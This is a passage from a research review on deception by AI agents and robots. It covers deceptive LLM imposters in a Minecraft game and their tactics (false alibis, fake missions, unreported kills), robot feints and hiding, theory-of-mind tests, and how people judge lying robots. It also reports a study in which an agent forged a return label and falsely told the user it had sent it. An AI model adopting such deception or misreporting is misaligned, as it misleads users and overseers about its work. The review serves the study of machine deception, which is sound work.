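| Buffer, long-term planning | Buffer, step by step | 59.7% |

Against the same crewmates, imposters with the record and step-by-step choice beat those with the buffer and long-term planning by almost 12 points. If the matches were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 200 tries. Ahn and colleagues attribute the gap to matches between different models, because the two set-ups tied at 50% when each model played itself. But those results are based on only 24 matches per set-up.

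Long-term planning did worse in both tournament comparisons, although it had a small advantage in the first experiment. The effect of the agent's written record of others' beliefs is harder to isolate, because the only comparison that changed memory also changed planning. Neither planning nor the record gave a dependable advantage across the experiments, so keeping such a record does not guarantee better deception, even when the agent updates it at every step.

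More deliberation could make an imposter less successful. The researchers reran GPT-5-mini's 24 imposter matches from one pairing with the model set to reason for longer, and its win rate fell from 58% to 21% ($p < 0.01$). It kept delaying kills until there was no chance of a witness, while the crewmates carried on with their missions.

For GPT-4.1-mini, the crewmates' setup had the largest effect. Its imposters won 60% of matches against crewmates with the belief record and step-by-step choice, but only 25% against crewmates with the buffer and long-term planning. The crewmates' wins in these matches all came from finishing their missions, so they had probably become faster at missions rather than better at identifying imposters.

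### Twenty-three kinds of deceptive act

Two of the researchers separately labelled every imposter step in 48 matches. One identified 23 kinds of deceptive act and the other 28. They merged finer distinctions and dropped a kind that only one of them had used, which left 23. They also sorted these by older schemes, including Whaley's division between hiding the real and showing the false.

Eleven kinds are non-verbal and twelve are verbal. The table shows how common each group was in the 192 matches, and how strongly the number of such acts in a match correlated with an imposter win (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

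| Group | Examples | Share of acts | Correlation with winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | Faking a mission, wandering innocently | 28.2% | −0.02 |
| Pursuit and killing | Stalking, checking for witnesses, fleeing | 29.2% | 0.29 |
| Reporting | Ignoring a body, reporting one's own kill | 2.3% | 0.27 |
| Falsification | False alibis, accusations, invented sightings | 36.9% | 0.16 |
| Equivocation | Partial admissions, "trust me" | 0.6% | 0.04 |
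| Verbal concealment | Vague statements, voting against one's own words | 2.7% | −0.04 |

Qwen3.6-27B labelled the matches on this scale. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.709 between the model and the human labels and 0.792 between the two people, so the model was a reasonable substitute. The human figure may be based on fewer matches than it seems, because one passage in the appendix mentions labels from the second person for only 10 matches.

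Both people had built the game, so Ahn and colleagues also asked an outside doctoral student to invent categories from five matches without seeing theirs. The student's 16 categories matched eight of the 23 kinds exactly and overlapped with 11 more. The other four kinds were all rare.

The labelling model also read a private line in which the agent stated the purpose of each action, for example that it was faking a mission to avoid suspicion. This is evidence of intention, which Sarkadi's definition requires and a fallen marker cannot provide. The language model writes the line for movements and missions, but when an imposter stalks, kills or flees, the software inserts a stock sentence whatever the model's reasons were, so the line is weaker evidence for those actions.

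Imposters combine single acts into longer sequences. Typically, an imposter stalks a victim, checks for witnesses, kills and escapes. An alibi, support from the other imposter and an accusation against somebody innocent follow in the next meeting.

In one match, the imposters adjusted their tactics to the state of the game. After an early kill, the players voted out an innocent crewmate at the meeting. The imposters then went about eight steps without killing, while they faked missions and watched for victims. They wrote in their plans that a kill at that point could lose them the game. After the next kill, one of them did not report the body. At the following meeting, the other admitted that being near two bodies looked bad, gave an alibi, and helped turn the vote against the crewmate who had reported the body.

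This deception is persistent and fairly sophisticated. The imposters had the plain buffer instead of the belief record, along with long-term planning, reflection and a prompt full of tactics. This single match was chosen as an illustration, so it shows what such an agent can do but not how often it does so.

### Did the deception win the matches?

Four non-verbal acts consistently correlated positively with winning: killing after checking for witnesses (0.43), fleeing afterwards (0.41), leaving a body unreported (0.27) and stalking (0.21). Among verbal acts, turning a target's own words against them had the highest correlation (0.21). Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal acts contributed more to winning than verbal ones.

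The correlations would look much the same if nobody had been fooled, because imposters win mainly by killing. An imposter must kill before it can flee from a kill, and a count of careful kills is largely a count of kills. The care is also not entirely the model's own, since the software makes every imposter look behind it before striking. Comparing matches with equal numbers of kills would have better tested whether the deception mattered. The researchers accept that some of the acts they labelled may simply be competent play.

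Talk also had limited influence on who won. Of the crewmates' 105 wins, 98 came from finishing missions and only seven from voting out both imposters. In 35 matches, no meeting took place. A good lie could still get a crewmate voted out, which brought the imposters closer to winning, but imposters who were bad at lying were unlikely to lose by a vote.

A training experiment suggests the same thing. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on records of matches that crewmates had won. Against one stronger imposter model, its win rate as a crewmate rose from 13% to 50% because it worked faster, while the share of imposters it helped vote out stayed at 19%. There were only 16 matches in each condition, but crewmates winning through faster work would also explain why lying mattered so little in the main experiment.

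Giving imposters bodies may nevertheless have changed how they deceived others. According to Ahn and colleagues, an earlier text-only study, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), found that imposters mostly equivocated instead of lying. In Minecraft, equivocation made up less than 1% of deceptive acts. An imposter that can fake a mission or leave the scene may have less need for careful wording. But the studies also differed in their models, prompts and labels, which may explain the result instead.

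### Where the tactics came from

The fuller imposter prompt includes advice to invent a specific alibi, build a case against one player and turn accusations back on the accuser. Imposters with this advice won 40 of 96 matches, and those without it won 47. The effect depended on the model. Qwen3.6-27B did better without the advice, GPT-4.1-mini did about equally well either way, and Gemini-3-flash and Gemma4-31B each did about 10 points better with it.

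Under the shorter prompt, the agent still reads some advice on deception. The planner's standard instructions recommend fake missions as a way to blend in, and the instructions for handling a body include a note that reporting one's own kill can deflect suspicion. Ahn and colleagues therefore make too strong a claim when they say that any deception under this prompt must come from the model's own reasoning. Alibis and accusations are better evidence of unprompted tactics, because the meeting instructions under the shorter prompt contain only the rules, the role and a warning not to be discovered.

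The game gives the imposter a role that requires deception, so its behavior is little evidence of whether the same model would mislead anyone unasked. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *AgentDecept*, testing newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on ordinary software tasks that put the agent under some pressure. One agent couldn't forward an unreadable return label, so it wrote a file of its own under the original name, sent that, and told the user it had sent the label. Rates of deception varied widely, with Gemini 3.1 Pro misleading users most often and Claude Opus 5 showing no clear case. These agents had no bodies and deceived only through their reports.

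### Twelve models compared

In the tournament, Gemini-3-flash was the best imposter, winning 70.8% of its 96 matches in that role. Kimi-K2.5 won 66.7% and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite 65.6%. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-26B-A4B came last with 36.5% each. Models that did well as imposters also tended to do well as crewmates (a correlation of 0.71), which suggests general competence at the game mattered more than a special talent for deceit. Scores on a separate test of honesty under pressure didn't significantly predict success as an imposter.

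Ahn and colleagues labelled the imposter matches of six models, three strong and three weak. Fake missions separated the two groups most clearly, with the strong models averaging 12.6 per match and the weak ones 1.9. Since the planner recommends fake missions to every imposter, part of this difference may reflect how well the models follow instructions. Fake missions had a correlation of 0.72 with winning, but with only six models, a correlation that strong would turn up by chance about one time in ten.

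Kimi-K2.5 won in a different way. It faked only 3.8 missions per match, and 43% of its deceptive acts were false statements in meetings, mostly accusations and support for its fellow imposter.

The weakest players failed in more than one way. Qwen3.5-9B once called off a kill because it saw two witnesses who weren't in the game. In another match, it correctly noticed a witness beside its victim, then kept choosing victims with other players nearby. It also announced in a meeting, "I am the Imposter", while correcting a claim that it was dead. A model of what others believe would have helped it avoid revealing its role, but not avoid seeing witnesses who weren't there.

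### Do such agents understand false beliefs?

Win rates measure only indirectly whether an agent understands what others believe. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly with 590 scenes in simulated homes, 390 involving a false belief and 200 a hidden goal. In one scene, Alice puts an apple on the table and leaves, and David moves it to the fridge. Alice then comes back and walks around. A model watches the video, states what Alice believes and where the apple really is, and then plans how a household robot should help.

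This is close to Wimmer and Perner's false-belief task, with an action added at the end. The table compares people with some of the models. The belief and decision scores, out of 100, measure how similar an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. The last column shows the percentage of reference actions that the answer contained.

| | Beliefs | Decisions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.8 | 56.7 | 26.3 |
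| GPT-4o | 39.5 | 34.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 33.9 | 2.5 |
| Model trained on the scenes | 46.5 | 47.1 | 15.4 |

People's low score for actions suggests that the measure is strict, presumably because there are several good ways to hand someone an apple. The models still scored far lower than people. Their predictions were often based on the setting instead of what the person did. In a kitchen, for example, a model might predict cleaning when the person was searching for something.

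The models did much better when the characters talked about their beliefs and goals. With dialogue, some open models outscored people. This matters for a deceptive robot because its target will rarely say what it believes. It may also help explain why the imposters' belief records were of so little use, since players can't speak in the task phase and imposters must infer crewmates' beliefs from their actions.

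GPT-4o scored 2.9% on actions when it wrote out beliefs and intentions before acting, compared with 0.8% when it answered directly and 0.9% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. All three scores are so low that this is only weak evidence that writing out beliefs and intentions helps.

The task also has a weakness as a test of belief, because a robot that fetches the missing object from wherever it is will usually help, whatever it thinks Alice believes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can choose the right action despite earlier mistakes if it knows where the object ended up. This shortcut doesn't work in Wimmer and Perner's task. It doesn't work for deception either, because a deceiver has to act on what its target believes rather than on what is true.

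A later test, which included a newer model than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found a similar gap between stating beliefs and using them. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) put teams of agents in a simulated house where each knew different things and could send few messages. To succeed, an agent had to work out what its partners didn't know and tell them. On the harder half of the tasks, none of seven models, including GPT-5.4, completed any task in all three attempts, but the same models answered 45% of direct questions about their partners' knowledge correctly.

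The zero is partly due to the test's design. Succeeding three times in a row is much harder than answering one question, and the researchers generated the hard tasks largely from examples that earlier models had failed. Averaged over single attempts, GPT-5.4 completed 3% of the hard tasks and answered 44% of the questions. The gap wasn't consistent on the easier half, where Gemini-Pro completed 39% of the tasks but answered only 28% of the questions. An agent can therefore describe a partner's belief but fail to act on it, or act successfully without describing it well.

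### From simulated bodies to physical robots

Agents in Minecraft avoid much of what made deception difficult for Wagner and Arkin's hider. A simulated imposter never knocks something over by accident, and it can read everyone's location from the map. A physical robot would have to build that map from its own camera.

The models that control many current robots aren't designed to track other minds either. They mostly turn each observation straight into an action and keep no lasting beliefs about how other agents behave, according to *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026), which adds a separate belief tracker to such a model. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) gives a language model a similar module for estimating a human partner's hidden goal. In a pilot with people, the module updated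 its estimate only twice per task, because it ran on every second trial and people needed about five trials.

Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, extended belief tracking to a physical robot. Their robot keeps two maps, one of where it estimates objects are and one of where it estimates a person believes they are. Whenever it sees the person, it estimates the route they have taken since it last saw them, works out which objects they could have seen on the way, and updates only those on the person's map. It then compares the two maps and tells the person about misplaced objects that matter for what they want to do.

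The researchers measured the system's accuracy in simulation and then ran the same software on a wheeled robot called Stretch. The method assumes that people notice everything in front of them, and it estimates where they are looking from the direction of their hips and shoulders. It still lets a robot use its own camera to build and update a separate record of a particular person's false beliefs. The robot uses this record to correct those beliefs, but a deceptive robot could use it to find the ones it would benefit from leaving uncorrected.

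## How to tell whether a robot represents a belief

Kolb and colleagues' robot keeps a separate map of where it estimates a person believes objects are, and anyone with the program can inspect that map. Few robots are this easy to check. A trained neural network has no variable labelled "what the seeker thinks", and a language model can write that a crewmate suspects it and then ignore the sentence. Researchers then have to work from behaviour, and it is easy to mix up three questions:

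- Did the mark end up with a false belief?
- Did the robot act as it did because the mark would be misled?
- Do people see the act as deceptive?

Most experiments on deceptive robots count wrong guesses, escapes or wins. These measures show whether the other agent was fooled, but they reveal little about why the robot acted as it did. Even Masters and Sardina's shortest routes often counted as deceptive, although the planner was only minimising distance. To find out why a robot did something, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes too.

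### Tests that a robot could fail

Suppose a robot has to leave a parcel in the right-hand one of two lockers. A watcher then opens one locker and keeps whatever is inside. The robot gets 10 points if the parcel is safe, and loses 2 points if it feints by driving up to the left-hand locker first. A watcher who sees the route has a 90% chance of opening the locker that the robot seemed to favour, and a watcher who sees nothing picks at random. If the watcher sees the route, a feint therefore earns $0.9 \times 10 - 2 = 7$ points on average, while driving straight to the right-hand locker earns $0.1 \times 10 = 1$.

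Three robots might decide when to feint in different ways. The first has a fixed feint, which it performs whenever a person is in the room. The second follows an eye rule and feints whenever its camera detects a pair of eyes. The third uses a model of the watcher to estimate what the watcher has seen and heard and to predict which locker the watcher will open, then makes whichever move brings more reward. In the ordinary case, all three feint and fool the watcher equally often, so we can't tell them apart by counting successes.

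Four kinds of change can:

1. **Change what the watcher can perceive.** The watcher puts on one of two visors. Both look black from outside, but the wearer can see through the one with the red rim and not through the one with the blue rim. The robot has learned this beforehand by looking through each visor with its own camera. Nothing else in the room is different. Psychologists have proposed similar tests for chimpanzees.
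2. **Give the watcher a true belief.** Within the robot's hearing, someone tells the watcher that the parcel is going on the right. The watcher now opens the right-hand locker 95% of the time, whatever the robot does. As a control, someone speaks the same words while the watcher is wearing ear defenders.
3. **Bring in a new kind of watcher.** This one expects tricks, and 90% of the time opens the locker that the robot seemed to avoid. The robot learns this from a description, not from losing parcels.
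4. **Remove the benefit.** Someone locks both lockers, so the parcel is safe in any case.

| Situation | Points for a feint | Points for going straight | Fixed feint | Eye rule | Model of the watcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 7 | 1 | Feints | Feints | Feints |
| Visor the watcher can't see through | 3 | 5 | Feints | Goes straight | Goes straight |
| Visor the watcher can see through | 7 | 1 | Feints | Goes straight | Feints |
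| Watcher hears the truth | −1.5 | 0.5 | Feints | Feints | Goes straight |
| Same words, ear defenders on | 7 | 1 | Feints | Feints | Feints |
| Watcher expects tricks | −1 | 9 | Feints | Feints | Goes straight |
| Lockers locked | 8 | 10 | Feints | Feints | Goes straight |

The opaque visor test detects a robot that uses a fixed feint, but a robot that follows the eye rule passes it. Detecting the eye rule requires a transparent visor or a watcher who has heard the truth. Locking the lockers is the weakest test of belief. It shows only whether the robot feints for gain, because a robot could pass by checking the locks without knowing anything about the watcher.

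The tests also need control rows, where the robot should still feint, because a robot that never feinted would give the right answer in every row where going straight works better. Only the first attempt at each row should count, since a robot could learn the right response to a blue rim by trial and error without knowing what a visor does.

### A robot that works out what a person will see

*Manipulating Mental States Through Physical Action* (Gray and Breazeal, 2014) describes a robot that should pass the visor tests if it knew how visors work. The robot plays a game against a person. Each has a football and a cylinder behind a divider, and each carries one of them to a hidden goal area. The person wins if both carry the same kind of object. The robot goes first and has to carry the cylinder past the person.

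To plan its move, the robot runs a copy of its own control software, cut off from the real sensors and motors, faster than real time. The copy tries out sequences of actions in simulation. At each moment it calculates from the geometry what the person could see, and updates a separate record of the person's beliefs. This record counts the person as knowing where an object is if and only if the person appears to have seen it there. The search abandons any sequence that would give the person a belief the robot is supposed to prevent. When the goal was for the person to believe that the robot had the football and not the cylinder, the search found a solution in which the robot carried the football openly in its right hand and the cylinder behind its back in its left.

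Wagner and Arkin's hider had to learn beforehand which evidence would point to which corridor. Gray and Breazeal's robot calculates the effect of each action each time, so it should hide the cylinder differently if the person stands somewhere else. Moving the person would be a good test, but Gray and Breazeal did not try this with their participants. Instead, they varied the robot's goal and showed each of 113 people online a video of one of three versions, filmed from the opponent's position.

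| What the robot did | Chose football | Chose cylinder | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the football, hid the cylinder | 31 | 7 | 3 |
| Hid the cylinder, no decoy | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Carried the cylinder openly | 3 | 31 | 1 |

The choices are strong evidence that the trick misled people. The evidence that the robot represented their beliefs comes from its program, because a robot that always put the cylinder behind its back would have produced the same video.

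The model of the person is also limited to what people see. It leaves out what they infer, so it can't predict that someone who notices an arm held behind a back will wonder what is in the hand.

### Intention as a causal claim

Ward and colleagues (2023) defined intention and deception in terms of what an agent would have done if its actions had produced different effects. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains their definitions with a war game. A defender is either strong or weak, and chooses to defend or retreat. An attacker sees this choice but not the defender's strength, and its best strategy is to attack only if the defender retreats. The defender therefore defends even when it is weak, and the attacker then holds back because it wrongly believes the defender is strong.

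On this account, an agent intentionally causes an outcome if getting that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To test whether the weak defender intended to prevent the attack, we can fix the attacker's decision at "don't attack" and see whether the defender would still defend. Suppose it loses 1 point by defending while weak and 3 points by being attacked. Normally it loses 1 by defending and 3 by retreating, so it defends. If no attack can come, it loses 1 by defending and nothing by retreating, so it retreats. The defender bluffs only when bluffing can affect the attacker's decision, so it did intend to prevent the attack.

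An agent then deceives another about a proposition if it meets three conditions:

- it intentionally causes the other's decision;
- the other has a false belief about the proposition;
- the deceiver does not itself believe the proposition.

These definitions refer only to behaviour, so an artificial system can meet them without being conscious or having any particular internal design. It must, however, be an agent, which the paper defines as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Shim and Arkin's squirrel robot is not an agent in this sense, because it would keep visiting empty locations even if this didn't affect the thief. A trained network is harder to classify. It would have learned a different policy if its trainers had changed the game before training, but its policy may stay the same if they change the game afterwards. Whether it intends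 anything then depends on whether the training process counts as part of the agent.

The definition is useful for checking a system without seeing inside it. But it requires the deceiver to intentionally cause the other agent's decision, not the other agent's belief, so a robot can mislead on purpose in this sense without representing a belief. For example, a defender that had merely learned that defending keeps attackers away would qualify, even if nothing in it represented what the attacker thinks.

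### Does a table or a note count as a belief about a belief?

The functional view holds that a state is a belief about a belief if it functions as one, whether it is a probability, a map or an English sentence. For a robot and its mark, the state must meet four conditions. It must change with what the mark perceives, not simply with the facts. It must be able to differ from the robot's own view of the world. Together with the mark's goals, it must yield predictions of what the mark will do. Finally, it must affect what the robot does.

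Predicting the mark's actions from its goals is the part that simple systems most often lack. The last robot in the locker example might contain only a table of responses, such as "saw a feint, opens left". *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features* (Terada and Yamada, 2017) draws a related distinction between two ways in which people predict one another. In mind-reading, people assume that an internal state, such as an intention, lies behind a variety of behaviours, whereas in behaviour-reading they rely on the behaviour itself.

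Changing the watcher's goal would show whether a robot represents the watcher's belief or only has a table of responses. If the watcher now needs an empty locker and thinks the parcel is in the left one, the watcher will open the right one. A robot that stores the watcher's belief separately from the watcher's goal can predict this at once, while a robot with a table of responses will keep predicting "left" until it has learned a new table.

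By this standard, Wagner and Arkin's hider is a borderline case, because its model doesn't clearly separate the seeker's belief from the seeker's next move. The deceptive arm and Gray and Breazeal's robot both represent a belief but don't use it to predict an action. Huang and Zhu's evader does all four parts of the job when it uses the pursuer's belief and costs to predict where the pursuer will fly.

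A written note such as "Red suspects me" is clear to anyone who reads it, but the agent that wrote it may act no differently because of it. Ahn and colleagues compared agents that keep notes with agents that don't, but this changes the whole memory, so it can't show whether an agent uses a particular note. A more direct test is to edit one entry. If a researcher lowers a crewmate's suspicion score from 0.9 to 0.1 and changes nothing else, an imposter that uses the record should become bolder around that crewmate.

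One objection to the functional view is that such states have meaning only because programmers assign it. The same table of probabilities could describe a seeker or the weather. The functional reply is that what the numbers represent depends on what makes them change. If they change when the seeker's view is blocked but not when it rains, they track the seeker. This reply works well for Kolb and colleagues' robot, which updates its map when it sees the person, but badly for the arm, which plans its whole reach in advance and would calculate the same probabilities in an empty room. The arm represents the beliefs of an imagined observer, which match a real observer's beliefs only through luck or good design.

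A long enough list of rules could pass any fixed set of tests, so the tests need to include combinations of features that nobody anticipated. Ten features of a situation that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. A robot that handles new combinations correctly after seeing only a few probably isn't working from a list of rules.

Some philosophers don't think function alone is enough to attribute belief or intention. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) accepts that terms like "believes" call for care, but finds it fairly unproblematic that machines have informational states, and sees no major obstacle to second-order ones, such as taking content to be true or false. Deception requires more than this, however. A deceiver needs a record of what someone else takes to be true, and a robot can mark its own data as false without keeping such a record.

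In *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review of research on human-robot interaction, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025) argue that a robot can't technically deceive and can only be an instrument of deception, for which its developers are responsible. This is mainly a claim about responsibility, and it is compatible with the functional view because a robot can represent someone's false beliefs even if its developers are to blame for the deception.

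### Should robots model minds at all?

The tests assume that modelling beliefs is worth doing. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (April 2026), Malte Jung challenges the dominance of that idea in robotics. Jung says that work based on theory of mind assumes that the meaning of behaviour comes from hidden mental states, that understanding others requires inference, and that a passive observer has everything needed to make that inference. The false-belief task relies on all three assumptions, since the child watches a story and takes no part in it.

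Jung argues that people mostly make sense of each other by responding. A raised hand becomes a greeting when the other person treats it as one. "Thank you" is better understood as the reply a situation calls for than as a result of feeling grateful. Jung cites language models as evidence that a system can produce sensible replies by predicting a plausible next action, without inferring anyone's mental state. Jung therefore concludes that robots should learn how to enter an interaction, keep it going and repair it when it breaks down.

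Jung concedes that theory of mind is valuable and accounts for some situations. The best reply is that deception is one of them. Two people can settle what a wave means between them because both have an interest in doing so. But a robot hiding a cylinder behind its back can't ask whether the person has seen it, and by the time the person's response shows that they have, the deception has already failed. Before the person responds, the robot has to predict what that particular person will and won't know.

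This reply is strongest for one-shot deception. In a longer encounter, a deceiver can watch for signs of doubt and change its story. A robot that did this well might deceive more successfully than one with an elaborate model of its target but no feedback. Jung's point about onlookers also applies to testing, since a system may do much better or worse when it takes part in an interaction than when it answers questions about a story.

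### How far language models' success carries over

Researchers have given language models many such stories. According to Keller and Eisenmann, GPT-4 matched people on standard false-belief tasks, but those tasks had probably been in its training data. On tasks written from scratch, it scored about 10 percentage points below people.

In 2023, Tomer Ullman made small changes to false-belief stories so that the person in the story no longer had a false belief. In one classic story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original version, failed to recognise that the person could now see the popcorn. This is a verbal version of the visor test, and the model behaved like a robot with a fixed rule.

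Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi and colleagues (2025) traced many of the errors to poor knowledge of the world. The models had failed to infer that people can see what is inside a transparent bag, and when the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared. So a failed test doesn't prove that a system can't represent beliefs. A robot could model the watcher well and still fail the visor test because it misunderstands how visors work.

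The models in those studies are now old. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer ones between August and October 2025, and had them play games instead of reading. In one game, the models played an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. Some models were also prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing their own.

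| Model | Average payoff, plain prompt | Average payoff, prediction first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 with the extra prompt, did about as well as the 67 people who played. The others did worse. In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned at different depths, GPT-5 adjusted its own depth to the opponent's and outperformed people, which it could not have done just by memorising stories.

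However, the table also shows that asking Gemini for a prediction raised its payoff by more than half, although its predictions were significantly worse than guessing. The gain therefore didn't come from knowing what the employer would do. The prompt may have helped by breaking up repetitive play, since groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more. A score can improve for reasons unrelated to modelling the opponent, so there is good reason to measure the predictions as well.

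These games have two or three moves and clear payoffs. In Juneja and colleagues' longer tasks, models could often describe what a partner knew but not act on it. So at least the stronger models show the ability well beyond the stories, but success in one format is still weak evidence of success in another.

### Cheating, surprising and lying robots

People have their own ways of deciding whether a robot is being deceptive. In 2010, Elaine Short and colleagues at Yale had 73 students play rock-paper-scissors with Nico, a humanoid robot. *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, a set of lecture slides by Short's co-author Hart, describes three versions of the 20-round game. In the first, Nico played fairly. In the second, it claimed in three rounds to have won when it had lost or tied. In the third, it also changed its hand to the winning sign.

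Students took the false announcements for a malfunction and the changed hand for cheating. According to Esposito and colleagues, the students used active verbs for the changed hand, describing it as something Nico was doing to win, and passive verbs for the false announcements. Both tricks made the game more engaging. The students could see both hands, so neither trick was likely to give them a false belief about who had won. Terada and Ito (2011), in *HAI for Deceiving People*, therefore class the behaviour as cheating more than deception.

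One of the researchers was operating Nico by remote control. That person planned both the false announcements and the changed hand, yet the students thought the announcements were a malfunction and the changed hand was deliberate.

*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, a follow-up study with 80 people, compared cheating with cursing and insults over 30 rounds. People reacted strongly to all three, but only cheating made them say more to the robot.

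Surprise seems to be part of why people feel deceived by a robot. In *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?* (2011), Terada and Ito had people play a Japanese children's game, Daruma-san ga koronda, with a robot. One player chants a phrase while the others creep closer, then turns to catch anyone who is still moving. The robot at first seemed unable to chant or move quickly, then suddenly sped up, and people felt that it had deceived them. Esposito and colleagues describe what appears to be the 2010 report of the same experiment. They say that it had 20 participants and that people also found the robot's motion less predictable after the change.

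Terada and Ito argue that people normally understand a machine by the rules it follows. When it does something the rules don't predict, people can conclude that it has broken down or that it has an intention, and they can feel deceived only if they conclude that it has an intention. Terada and Ito treat the feeling of being deceived as evidence about the person and deliberately leave open whether the robot has any intentions. A timer that switched the robot from slow to fast would produce the same feeling.

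### When people miss a real plan

People can also overlook a robot's model of an observer. Five of the 12 people who competed with Dragan and colleagues' robot arm for a bottle didn't think it had misled them on purpose. Three blamed the arm's mechanics, even though two practice rounds had shown them that it could reach directly for either bottle. The other two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, but the robot had planned it from its model of the observer.

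After the deceptive reach, people rated the robot as a better adversary ($p < 0.001$) and trusted it less ($p < 0.01$). They also found it more engaging, though that result is not significant after correcting for testing several ratings at once. Its intelligence rating rose by 0.75 points out of 7, which could be chance. One person who thought the trick was deliberate trusted the robot as much as before, because it had broken no rules.

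Gray and Breazeal's participants disagreed in a similar way when a second video showed the cylinder behind the robot's back. Of the 41 who had seen the decoy, 18 now chose the cylinder, and 11 of those said the robot was hiding it or gave a similar reason. Another 15 had no preference. Of those 15, six described the robot's movements without mentioning a motive, and three suspected a further trick.

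### Calling it a lie

Kneer asked whether people would apply the word "lie" to a robot. Each of 333 people read a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist who is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, but he tells a guest she isn't in the hotel. In one version she is there, and in the other she has just gone out, so Ken's statement is accidentally true.

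When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. About three-quarters or more of every group thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest, although people were more likely to say this about the human when the statement turned out to be true ($p < 0.001$). They blamed the robot as much as the human.

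This is good evidence about how people use the word "lie", but it doesn't show that they can recognise a lying robot. The story told Kneer's participants what Ken thinks, so they never had to work out whether there was a belief behind the statement, which is the hard part with a real machine. Kneer notes that people's willingness to attribute mental states to a machine also depends on the setting. In another study, people who accepted a machine's painting as art still refused to say that the machine had wanted to make a painting.

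### Why people's judgements don't settle the matter

Esposito and colleagues reviewed 16 studies from the period up to early 2024, with 2,663 participants, 1,565 of whom came from a single study. Deception usually lowered trust, but deceptive movements and cheating often made a robot more engaging. The reviewers didn't combine the results statistically because the studies measured such different things.

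The reasons people gave are more informative than the averages. In a study of an exercise robot that claimed feelings or preferences, people who judged it not deceptive often explained that it was a machine. In a game where a robot secretly evened out the wins, the more suspicious players were also more inclined to think the robot was malfunctioning. Such judgements depend on what people think machines are like, so two people can watch the same act and disagree.

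Babel and colleagues distinguish the human traits that people attribute to a machine from the properties it possesses. These attributions affect whether people trust a robot, blame it or watch it more closely next time, but they can be wrong. People credited Nico with a motive that belonged to its operator, while five of the 12 people whose inferences the arm was built to predict gave it no credit. An observer couldn't correct either mistake from a single performance. In the ordinary case, the three locker robots all make the same feint, so nobody watching could tell which of them had a model of the watcher.
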